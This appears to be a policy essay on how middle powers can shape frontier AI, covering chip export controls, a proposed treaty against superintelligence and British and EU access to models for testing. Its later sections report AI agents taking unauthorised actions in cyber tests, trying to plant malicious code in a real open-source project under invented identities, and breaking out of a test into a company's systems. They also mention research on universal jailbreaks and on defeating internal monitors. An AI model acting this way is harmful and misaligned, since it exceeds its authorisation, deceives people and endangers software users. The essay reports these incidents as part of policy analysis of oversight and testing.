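However, very few governments could make this threat. The EU can regulate its market without any other country's consent, but a country that neither makes advanced chips nor supplies their manufacturers has nothing to withhold. The United States is in the best position, and has already shown that it will demand export licences for models as well as chips. Law is therefore important to Belfield's route, but its power comes largely from technical capacity.

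It would also need much better enforcement than existing export controls. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would probably be enough for more than one frontier training cluster if they were all in one place. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power and a concentrated chip supply. Better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many smaller sites, would weaken the argument.

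### Late releases, ageing rules and retaliation

Critics of the Brussels Effect think software may be too easy to split into regional versions for EU rules to spread worldwide. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) notes that code is much more flexible than a conveyor belt. It predicts worldwide changes to platforms like LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a single international network of users. But a company that builds separate hiring systems for different countries could follow the EU's rules only in Europe.

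A developer can also release the same model later in Europe, an option that the three-way choice leaves out. Suppose the invented company needs three months to finish its European paperwork. Delaying only the European launch would cost at most $0.5 billion, a quarter of its yearly profit there, while delaying the launch worldwide could cost $2.5 billion, so the company would launch elsewhere first. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four American companies, notes that developers have sometimes released models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so that law alone cannot explain delays in both places.

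Delay weakens the argument less than it first appears to. A developer has good reason to consider European requirements during training if it expects to enter Europe eventually, since changing a finished model may cost more. If Europeans then get the same model as everyone else, with the same safeguards, those requirements may have changed the model worldwide. If they get a version with features removed, the EU has influenced only what is available in Europe, and its residents go without those features.

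AI also changes faster than legislation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the AI Act's approach to frontier models may stop working if progress no longer depends on ever larger initial training runs. Many more companies might then produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on a general sense of which ones matter.

Belfield's threshold has a similar weakness. If algorithms keep improving at the current pace, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train today will take about an eighth of that in two years, and will fall below the threshold. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. That makes sense if the main concern is the unknown abilities of each new generation. But if governments are worried about a particular ability, such as hacking, the threshold would have to fall, and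 they would have more developers to supervise.

Lawmakers can write more durable rules by requiring a process, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, and leaving the details to later guidance. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the AI Act largely does this, but argues that this approach makes the Act less likely to become a world standard. Companies and foreign governments can more easily adopt a clear rule than an open-ended one that regulators are still working out. Crum expects regulators to learn from one another instead, with the EU borrowing ideas as well as supplying them. This seems a fair description of how governments might cope with a technology they don't yet understand, though it gives the EU considerably less power than Bradford's theory does.

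The most serious objection is that foreign governments can retaliate, which undermines the assumption that the decision belongs to the company. Bradford wrote in 2014 that foreign governments were passive spectators who could do little about the EU's rules. That description no longer fits the United States. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. In April 2026, another senior official blamed the EU's law on competition in digital markets for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with Europe on AI.

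In the worked example, the company could lose at most the $2 billion it earns in Europe. Tariffs can cost European exporters far more, and those exporters will complain to their own governments. The EU may therefore find a rule too expensive to keep even if every AI company would accept it.

Defenders of regulatory power can reply that the United States would hardly use its bargaining power against rules that had no effect, and that threats work partly because some Europeans want weaker rules anyway. World Commerce Review says that American pressure had support in member states and in the Commission itself before the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties. This is closer to Bradford's prediction that the main limits on the EU's power would come from inside the EU.

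Both replies make regulatory power depend on politics as well as law. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) accordingly counts a state as having control over AI only if it is able and willing to exercise that control. Bradford's conditions include a preference for strict rules, but a popular law is easier to pass than to keep when carmakers and farmers are paying for it through tariffs.

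## The argument that strategic will decides

Governments leave a good deal of power unused. The Dutch government is reluctant to threaten anyone with the loss of ASML's machines, and the EU has postponed parts of its AI law. In an interview with Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht said he thought no data centre deal yet guaranteed the host country access to frontier models, although developers badly wanted the computing power.

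If many states have something to bargain with, resources alone can't explain why few of them do. On this view, the deciding factor is whether leaders see the stakes and accept the consequences of acting. Two countries with equally good engineers and laws will have very different influence if only one is prepared to use them.

A determined government can also acquire resources that it seemed to lack. Germany is notorious for slow construction, but after the 2022 gas shock it built liquefied gas terminals within ten months. Leicht uses this example to argue that states willing to commit fully probably still have enough energy, money and talent for a frontier AI project. Even the project's $500 billion cost is comparable to special debt packages that Germany has taken on before.

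Strategic will can't close every gap. According to Brookings, five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The argument works best for countries that already have something valuable and don't use it.

### Awareness, priority and tolerance of retaliation

"Political will" is a vague phrase that people often use for whatever was missing when a policy failed. Splitting it into three parts that one can look for separately makes it more useful.

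| Part of will | What it means | Conduct that would show it | Conduct that shows little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Leaders understand what AI could do to their country | The head of government raises chips or model access in person, before a crisis | Publishing an AI strategy |
| Priority | They put AI ahead of other things they want | They take money, electricity or diplomatic favours away from another cause | Announcing investment that companies had already planned |
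| Tolerance of retaliation | They accept punishment by another government | They keep a policy after a tariff or a credible threat | Defying a threat that they believe is empty |

A government can have one of these without the others. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes Britain as uniquely aware among the middle powers of AI's importance. Yet Britain's reliance on American security guarantees would probably keep it out of a coalition that Washington opposed. Its proposed Manchester Compact, an international agreement on human control of AI, is consistent with this, since proposing it requires very little of Britain.

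It also matters what leaders are aware of. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, debates on AI sovereignty in many middle powers are mainly about dependency, market concentration and subordination to stronger countries. Large-scale dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks or rogue AI agents seem remote by comparison. Making leaders more aware of AI doesn't push every country in the same direction, because a government worried about dependency will usually want more AI, while one worried about losing control of AI will want developers to slow down.

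Awareness is also hard to create. Many European policymakers told Leicht that visits from the heads of AI companies had made them more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. He thinks a dramatic wake-up call is unlikely, since falling behind feels like a series of small disappointments.

### The diffusion rule and the awareness gap

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on their purchases of advanced American AI chips. It also restricted exports of some model weights. The rule put India in the middle tier, which endangered any plan for very large data centres there. It also put EU members in different tiers, which was a serious problem for joint European projects.

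Leicht argues that governments that understood AI would have protested or opened negotiations at the highest level. Instead, the affected countries mostly left the matter to fairly junior officials, and he saw no meaningful public reaction. He concludes that their leaders underestimate how fast AI is advancing and how much it will matter, and calls this the awareness gap.

His exception is the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati government recognised that it had enough money to buy chips and enough energy to run them, and it used both to negotiate an export deal that the rule would have blocked. According to Leicht, this deal was the immediate reason the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Soon afterwards, he called it the only semi-public feat of serious AI geopolitics by a middle power.

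The contrast was probably less stark than he suggests. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster on the rule's later history, mentions protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry, so some governments evidently did object, perhaps in private. Governments in the top tier had little to complain about because they faced few restrictions. Others may have decided to wait and see what a new president would do, and the rule was gone in four months without their having to offer anything.

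The Trump administration might have dropped the rule even without the Emirati deal. Leicht himself notes that parts of the administration wanted to sell as much American AI abroad as possible. The UAE's bargaining probably affected when the administration dropped the rule and how many chips the UAE could buy, but the case that it changed American policy as a whole is weaker.

The rule remained formally in place, but unenforced, for another 18 months. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department rescinded most of it in an interim rule that imposed new restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. They also need one if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese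 companies. The exception for American companies was foreseeable, since in 2025 Leicht had already drawn attention to a passing remark by Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, that exports might be easier if American firms ran the data centres.

The UAE got its chips and its data centre project, but Chatham House points out that it still relies on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI to build the site. The November rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the UAE's. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emiratis were in no position to ask for more, because persuading Washington to export the chips at all was contentious.

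Other governments reacted to the new rule much faster than Leicht would have predicted in 2025. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that within about a day, Singapore had begun talks with American officials, Indonesia had asked its industry about the likely effects, and a Thai vice minister had promised closer scrutiny of data centres.

Malaysia went further. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, discussed the matter with President Trump in Manila. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he told parliament that if Washington insisted, chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States. But he said he would refuse any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from making chips there for their own markets.

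This looks like awareness, and possibly priority. But Anwar also said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries. His red line also does not cover the new licences, which the United States can demand without Malaysia's agreement. So far, awareness of the stakes has won these governments a hearing but no visible concessions.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

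Bargaining for chips requires only modest will. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have designed an agreement that would require much more. They want middle powers to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence.

Conjecture and ControlAI start from the premise that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop it individually. In their view, a middle power will by default ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower respects its sovereignty after winning, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". The middle power also depends on the superpower to keep its AI under control, and if the superpower fails, everyone may die.

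The agreement would work alongside a system for verifying that nobody is doing dangerous AI research. One possible basis is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research. The United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition. Conjecture and ControlAI try to solve the harder problem of how to start one without them.

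Members would first restrict trade by controlling exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limiting imports of AI services from them. The plan cites the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents.

If a country continued dangerous research outside the verification system, members would impose escalating penalties, starting with tighter export controls and moving to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would tie each penalty to a specific red line in advance, so that the country knew what to expect and all members acted together. Acting together would also spread any retaliation among the members.

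In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, having agreed to treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This is the weakest part legally, because a treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't signed it, and the UN Charter allows self-defence in response to an armed attack. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept that a training run qualifies as one.

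The agreement would take effect only once its signatories represented at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. The delay is meant to protect early joiners by letting them declare their support without provoking a superpower while the group is still weak. After that, each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually one superpower might join to gain an advantage over the other, which would then have to follow.

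### Who would have to sign

The obvious founding members are rich democracies with some importance in the AI supply chain. The shares below use 2025 estimates of GDP at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and of population from the United Nations. World output that year was about $117 trillion, and the world population was 8.2 billion.

| | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
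|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| **All five** | **28.6%** | **8.9%** |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| **All five and India** | **32.1%** | **26.7%** |

The five easily pass the GDP test. They would also pass if GDP were measured by purchasing power, though with only about 22%. But they have less than half the population they need, a shortfall of about 900 million people. Adding India would more than close the gap. Without India, they would need at least four more countries, even if they recruited the most populous ones available: Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

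The EU and India could activate the agreement by themselves, with 21.5% of GDP and 23.3% of the population, but they would lack South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking equipment. The five rich members would have both of these as well as ASML, and still couldn't activate it. The thresholds measure how large and representative a coalition is, which may help its legitimacy, but they are a poor guide to how badly it could hurt an AI developer.

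They also make India's priorities decisive. Its government would have to give up AI services from American companies and risk its access to American chips to counter a danger that ranks low in most middle powers' debates on AI. Getting the EU to act would also be difficult, since its sanctions generally require the agreement of all 27 member governments.

### Defection, retaliation and the national interest

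In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but argues that their plan shows why it can't be done.

He sees an all-in strategy with no way out and great rewards for any member that defects. In *The Moonshot*, he imagines how this might happen to a coalition building its own frontier model. The United States offers Britain huge data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and Britain accepts. To prevent this, he would require members to hand over most of their money and computing power at the start, so that nobody can take them back. That would not work for a sanctions agreement, because a government has to keep up an embargo month after month and can stop whenever the burden gets too heavy.

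American retaliation makes defection more likely. The agreement tries to spread the damage, but Washington could concentrate tariffs on one member or withdraw military support from the one that needed it most. Leicht thinks such a response is now much more likely because AI and foreign technology rules have become prominent political issues. Officials could once build up a regulation quietly, and companies got used to it before politicians noticed. He doubts this will work again, even under a Democratic administration.

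His deepest objection is that governments with stretched budgets and fragile security want to use their scarce leverage for their national interest rather than a global mission. He adds that advocates who ask them to put the mission first lose credibility on more practical matters, such as preparing for AI-assisted crime or protecting the welfare state if American AI companies take over much of the economy's revenue.

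One of the proposal's co-authors, replying to another critic who raised similar points, said the agreement could include very heavy penalties for defection, which the first version did not. These would make it harder for countries to leave, but they would also deter countries from joining, and the plan needs many members before it can begin.

The critic also suggested that a superpower expecting superintelligence within two to five years would put up with enormous economic losses. The co-author largely agrees, and says this is why the plan includes self-defence. Economic measures might slow the superpowers down long enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent. The plan then depends on middle powers tolerating something much worse than tariffs, since several likely members rely on the United States for their defence.

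In the most substantial reply, the co-author concedes that shallow motives would be easy to break, but argues that it would be hard to bribe a government that expected even the best outcome of superintelligence to end its own state. On that premise, the plan does not conflict with the national interest. Leicht is aware of this argument and observes that nobody has got very far in convincing a government of it. He seems right about the present, so the whole plan depends on persuading governments, which no enforcement clause can do.

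Waiting for governments to be persuaded is also risky. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper from the same group, predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage as companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. Gabriel Alfour, who has written in support of a ban on superintelligence, warns that countries could become so captive that they lose any independent will to govern. Leicht expects some desperate governments to turn against AI development later, even if doing so is ruinous for them. If all three are right, middle powers may become willing to use their leverage only when they have little left.

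### Pooling chokepoints

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a response to *The Moonshot*, suggests something between a treaty against superintelligence and a $500 billion AI project. Middle powers would pool their chokepoints, meaning suppliers or inputs that many others depend on and cannot readily replace, and use them to bargain for access to American frontier models.

The pool might include ASML, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway. guywj accepts that ASML alone has given the Netherlands very little leverage, because the United States can escalate in trade, finance and security. A group with several chokepoints could resist longer. It could still fall apart if the United States got its members to leave one by one, but a joint frontier project could fail the same way, and its members would lose far more. If the group held together and still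 didn't get access, it could use the same organisation to build its own model.

Leicht proposes a similar threat as a "coercion shield" for the frontier project. Members would restrict supplies only if the United States stopped selling them chips. He finds this more promising than the usual talk about ASML, partly because the coalition would demand so little and partly because Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for it.

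The amount of will a government needs depends on what it demands, a point that general discussions of will tend to miss. Asking the United States to keep selling chips does not interfere with anyone's plans in Washington, whereas asking it to abandon superintelligence means asking it to give up what many American leaders see as the main prize. A coalition might have enough will for the first demand and far too little for the second. Even a modest threat may work only once. Stanford FSI warns that suppliers' customers will look for alternatives after the first threat, which would leave the coalition weaker in the next dispute.

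Leicht would rather avoid threats for now. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he recommends that countries offer to build about a gigawatt of data centre capacity within one to two years, in return for the same commercial access to frontier models as American customers get. He advises making these deals directly with developers, and cites Britain's technology agreement with the US government as a warning. American negotiators brought food safety standards into those talks, and OpenAI backed out of part of its planned investment. A developer with a valuable data centre abroad would also have a reason to lobby against export restrictions. This approach still requires awareness and some priority, because the host has to find land and electricity quickly, but much less tolerance of retaliation.

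### Telling will apart from success

Leicht recommends judging middle powers by their actions, and thinks their record looks poor, because the leaders at the frontier seem to plan five data centre expansions for each one that most middle powers announce. Actions are a better guide to will than the number of strategy papers, but using them can lead to circular reasoning, in which the UAE's success is taken as proof that it had the will and Europe's failure as proof that it didn't.

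The UAE's spending and its concessions on China were real sacrifices, so they are evidence of strategic will whether or not the bargain paid off. But the UAE could make them because it was rich and had energy to spare, so the case fits the argument for technical capacity nearly as well. A good comparison would be a country with the same advantages and less determination. Norway has an enormous wealth fund and plentiful hydropower, but it is an imperfect match because the diffusion rule put it in the top tier and gave it no comparable reason to bargain.

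A government's silence is even harder to interpret. One that has never thought about AI may behave exactly like one that has carefully concluded that it would lose a fight with Washington. Telling them apart requires evidence from inside the government, such as an estimate of the damage from American tariffs or a search for other suppliers. Without it, the awareness gap is only a plausible explanation for inaction. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, is careful not to assume that a country's position automatically gives it leverage, or that a favourable result must reflect a deliberate strategy.

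The argument would be more convincing if it could predict results. The November 2026 chip rule offers a test, because the Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Researchers could rate the five newly restricted countries on awareness, priority and tolerance of retaliation before anyone knows what Washington will grant them. If Malaysia, whose prime minister took the matter to Trump, gets no better terms than countries that only reviewed the rule, that would count against the argument. If Singapore does best, the reason could be either its determination or its record of enforcing the law.

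## Expertise or legal powers: how Britain and the European Union gained access to new models

Britain and the European Union began 2026 with opposite strengths. Britain had specialists at its AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law that could force a developer to hand over a model. The EU had a binding law, the AI Act, but its own testers had much less of a track record. Both wanted to examine the most capable models, preferably before anyone else could use them. Their experience that year is therefore a fairly good test of whether expert staff or legal authority gets a government access to new models.

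### An institute with experts and no powers

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November 2023. According to the OECD, it was the first government-backed body of its kind and the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada and elsewhere.

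The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year (about $89 million), less than a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion training run. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing infrastructure worth over £1.5 billion. Several of its leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team.

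The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, looks as large as Britain's AISI on paper, with more than 125 staff in April 2026, including a safety unit. But The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes rigid pay scales and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs, whereas AISI can pay above standard government rates. The AI Office started enforcement with a team of 36. Headcount is evidently a poor measure of a testing body, because its value depends on whether its staff can find things that the developer's own staff missed.

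AISI has no legal right of access to models, however. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had examined over 30, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Decoder gives a lower count of at least 16, of which only three were frontier models tested before their public launch. By July 2026, according to Narayan, AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

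### From seeing a model to changing it

The changes developers made after AISI's tests matter more than the number of models it has examined, because a government can examine a model thoroughly without changing it.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the company said it had, by September 2025, given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that no customer could use, and internal security information. It also gave them early versions of its safeguards and data from its classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The testers looked for ways around these protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

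The AI Security Institute seems to be good at testing AI companies' safeguards. In February 2026 it described an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks, or general-purpose ways around a model's safeguards, even against the best-defended systems. In July it reported on its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally.

It is harder to know how much of this the companies would have found alone. The evidence comes mostly from the companies, which want to show that outsiders have checked their work, and from ministers, who want AISI to look useful. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan describes working with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". That is probably true of some vulnerabilities. But getting a developer to repair a safeguard shows fairly little influence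 compared with persuading it to train a model differently or postpone its release.

AISI also had an unplanned effect on Anthropic's conduct. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten of them, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

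Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. AISI's report probably hastened this, but Anthropic had other reasons to act. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also found incidents when it reviewed its own testing. According to Ticong, Anthropic later reported that its next model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI probably deserves little credit for that improvement, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only five weeks after the July tests.

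### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview and published its results within about a week of the announcement. The model was the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. The results still won Britain some attention abroad. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many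 other countries wanted to learn from AISI.

The rest of Europe had little information about the model. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about it. The AI Act was of little immediate help. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, said that Anthropic would face binding obligations only if it put the model on the European market. Under EU guidelines, a company's internal use can sometimes count as putting a model on the market, but either way the Commission could not enforce these obligations until August.

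*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May, after weeks of requests, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic had also declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Around this time, OpenAI wrote to the Commission to offer its own cybersecurity model. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups also wrote to the Commission, demanding access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

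Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, but ENISA had to wait until September. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to Britain's AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times's finding that no major model had previously bypassed the institute in this way, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Nine days later, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

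| Model, with its 2026 release | Britain's AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Tested it and published results that month | No access |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, spring | Tested it and published results | OpenAI offered a cybersecurity version in May |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Tested it by July | ENISA confirmed to be testing it on 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
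| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it before release | ENISA had access about a week after release |

AISI may have lost less than the headlines suggested, because it could still study Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 and which Anthropic released to the public at the same time. But Fable 5.1 refuses the most sensitive work, so it is a poor guide to what the model can do without those restrictions. AISI also missed the period before launch, when Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards.

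### Why some testers got in and others did not

Expertise explains the events of April well. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had a proven track record. Germany has a bigger economy than Britain and an established cybersecurity agency, yet it was given talks but no access to the model. Without AISI, Britain would probably have been treated similarly.

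The comparison is imperfect because Britain also shares intelligence closely with the United States, which may have made Washington more willing to accept its access. Canada and Australia have the same relationship but younger AI institutes, so comparing Britain with them would help to separate the effect of expertise from that of intelligence ties.

Expertise does not explain what happened in September, since AISI knew at least as much then as it had in April. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

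Pressure from Washington better explains what happened in September. The US government had opposed any wider access to Mythos in the spring, and British officials told the Financial Times that they thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such pressure. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

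But AISI got to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to both AISI and ENISA in the same fortnight as the Mythos 5.1 dispute, so the US government was evidently not keeping every powerful model from European testers. It may have been stricter with Anthropic, which had clashed with it over military uses of its models and was the target of the June export order. Anthropic gave no public reason, so this is only a reasonable guess.

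A more mundane possibility is that the July incident made Anthropic reluctant to send its next model to a laboratory where the last one had attacked a real software project. Anthropic had just paused some outside cyber evaluations, and AISI was improving the security of its own testing environment, as it described in a blog post on 1 October. However, OpenAI kept sharing its models even though its agents had also misbehaved in the same tests, though less often.

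The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British regulation of online speech. His explanation seems unlikely, because Britain was already regulating online speech in April, when AISI got the model.

Commercial rivalry is the most natural explanation for OpenAI's behaviour. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse describes the company's offer as part of an effort by competitors to present themselves as alternatives while the EU was pressing Anthropic. OpenAI could win goodwill from an important regulator while giving up little, and its cooperation made Anthropic's refusal look worse. The EU benefited from a rivalry it had done nothing to create, and it can't count on rivalry to help it gain access to the next model.

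The law's effect is the hardest to judge. The AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission announced ENISA's tests less than six weeks later. In May a Commission spokesman had said that once its powers began, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if necessary. Companies that expected to come under its authority in August therefore had good reason to cooperate in June.

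On the other hand, OpenAI made its offer nearly three months before the powers took effect. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its tests look more like a negotiated arrangement than the use of a legal power. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether its pressure produced the agreement, which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, or what would happen if the tests found something serious.

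The most likely explanation is that Britain gained early access through its expertise, and that the EU gained access five months later through a combination of impending legal powers, political pressure and OpenAI's example. Neither expertise nor law was enough to secure access when Anthropic restricted its newest model to American organisations.

### What access now yields

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network it had built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April, and AISI had not deliberately left any way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

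Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also notes that real networks may be harder to break into than Zero Energy, which had no security team watching for intruders and a set-up mistake that gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack.

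Testing a model without its safeguards is more useful to a government, because safeguards can fail and another developer may release an equally capable model without them. Such a test requires a version that the developer doesn't sell, which testers can get only if the developer cooperates or a law compels it to. AISI tested OpenAI's model itself, so it did not have to rely on the company's description.

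The immediate effect was on defenders, whom the National Cyber Security Centre told to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI had already released both models. AISI's earlier findings on GPT-6 Astra show the same limit to its influence. AISI tested that model before release. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI can publish such a finding and discuss it with OpenAI, but it can't require OpenAI to get its agreement before releasing a model.

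The December results also cover only OpenAI's models. AISI says it expects to test models from other developers, but for now it needs their cooperation to do so.

### The case for compulsory testing in Britain

Seven weeks before the Mythos 5.1 dispute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel developers to provide models for testing, to set conditions for their release and to intervene when it identified harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical capacity as world-class but objected that AISI depended on the companies' goodwill and had no connection to regulatory action.

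The first of these powers would help the government see models, while the other two are much more ambitious and would let it change what developers do. A regulator that sets conditions has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and Zero Energy can't answer that. The institute had raised this problem in August 2025, when the government was planning an AI bill, by asking who would decide what "safe AI" meant and how the government could know that a system was ready for use, as reported in MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

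Narayan defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July, arguing mainly that it worked, since the three leading developers were already providing their core models before release. UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reports that he would consider compulsory testing if the existing mechanisms did not provide adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's decision in September looked like a small failure of this kind. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. One missing model does not end a relationship, but ministers have not said how many would, so they can easily put off the reconsideration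 they promised.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risks and stronger independent oversight. The government's response of 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. These regulators can deal with an AI system that a bank or hospital uses, but they do not supervise the training of the model behind it. A law would probably be popular. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* cites polls that put support for AI regulation as high as 89%, although people who favour regulation in general may disagree about any particular bill.

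It is less clear that a law would have got AISI the model it missed. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain might not have applied, just as the AI Act gave the EU little power over Mythos Preview in April. Britain would have to demand access to a developer's unreleased models as a condition of selling any others there. That is a stronger threat, but Britain's economy is less than a fifth the size of the EU's, so some developers might release their products late in Britain rather than comply. The US government might also retaliate.

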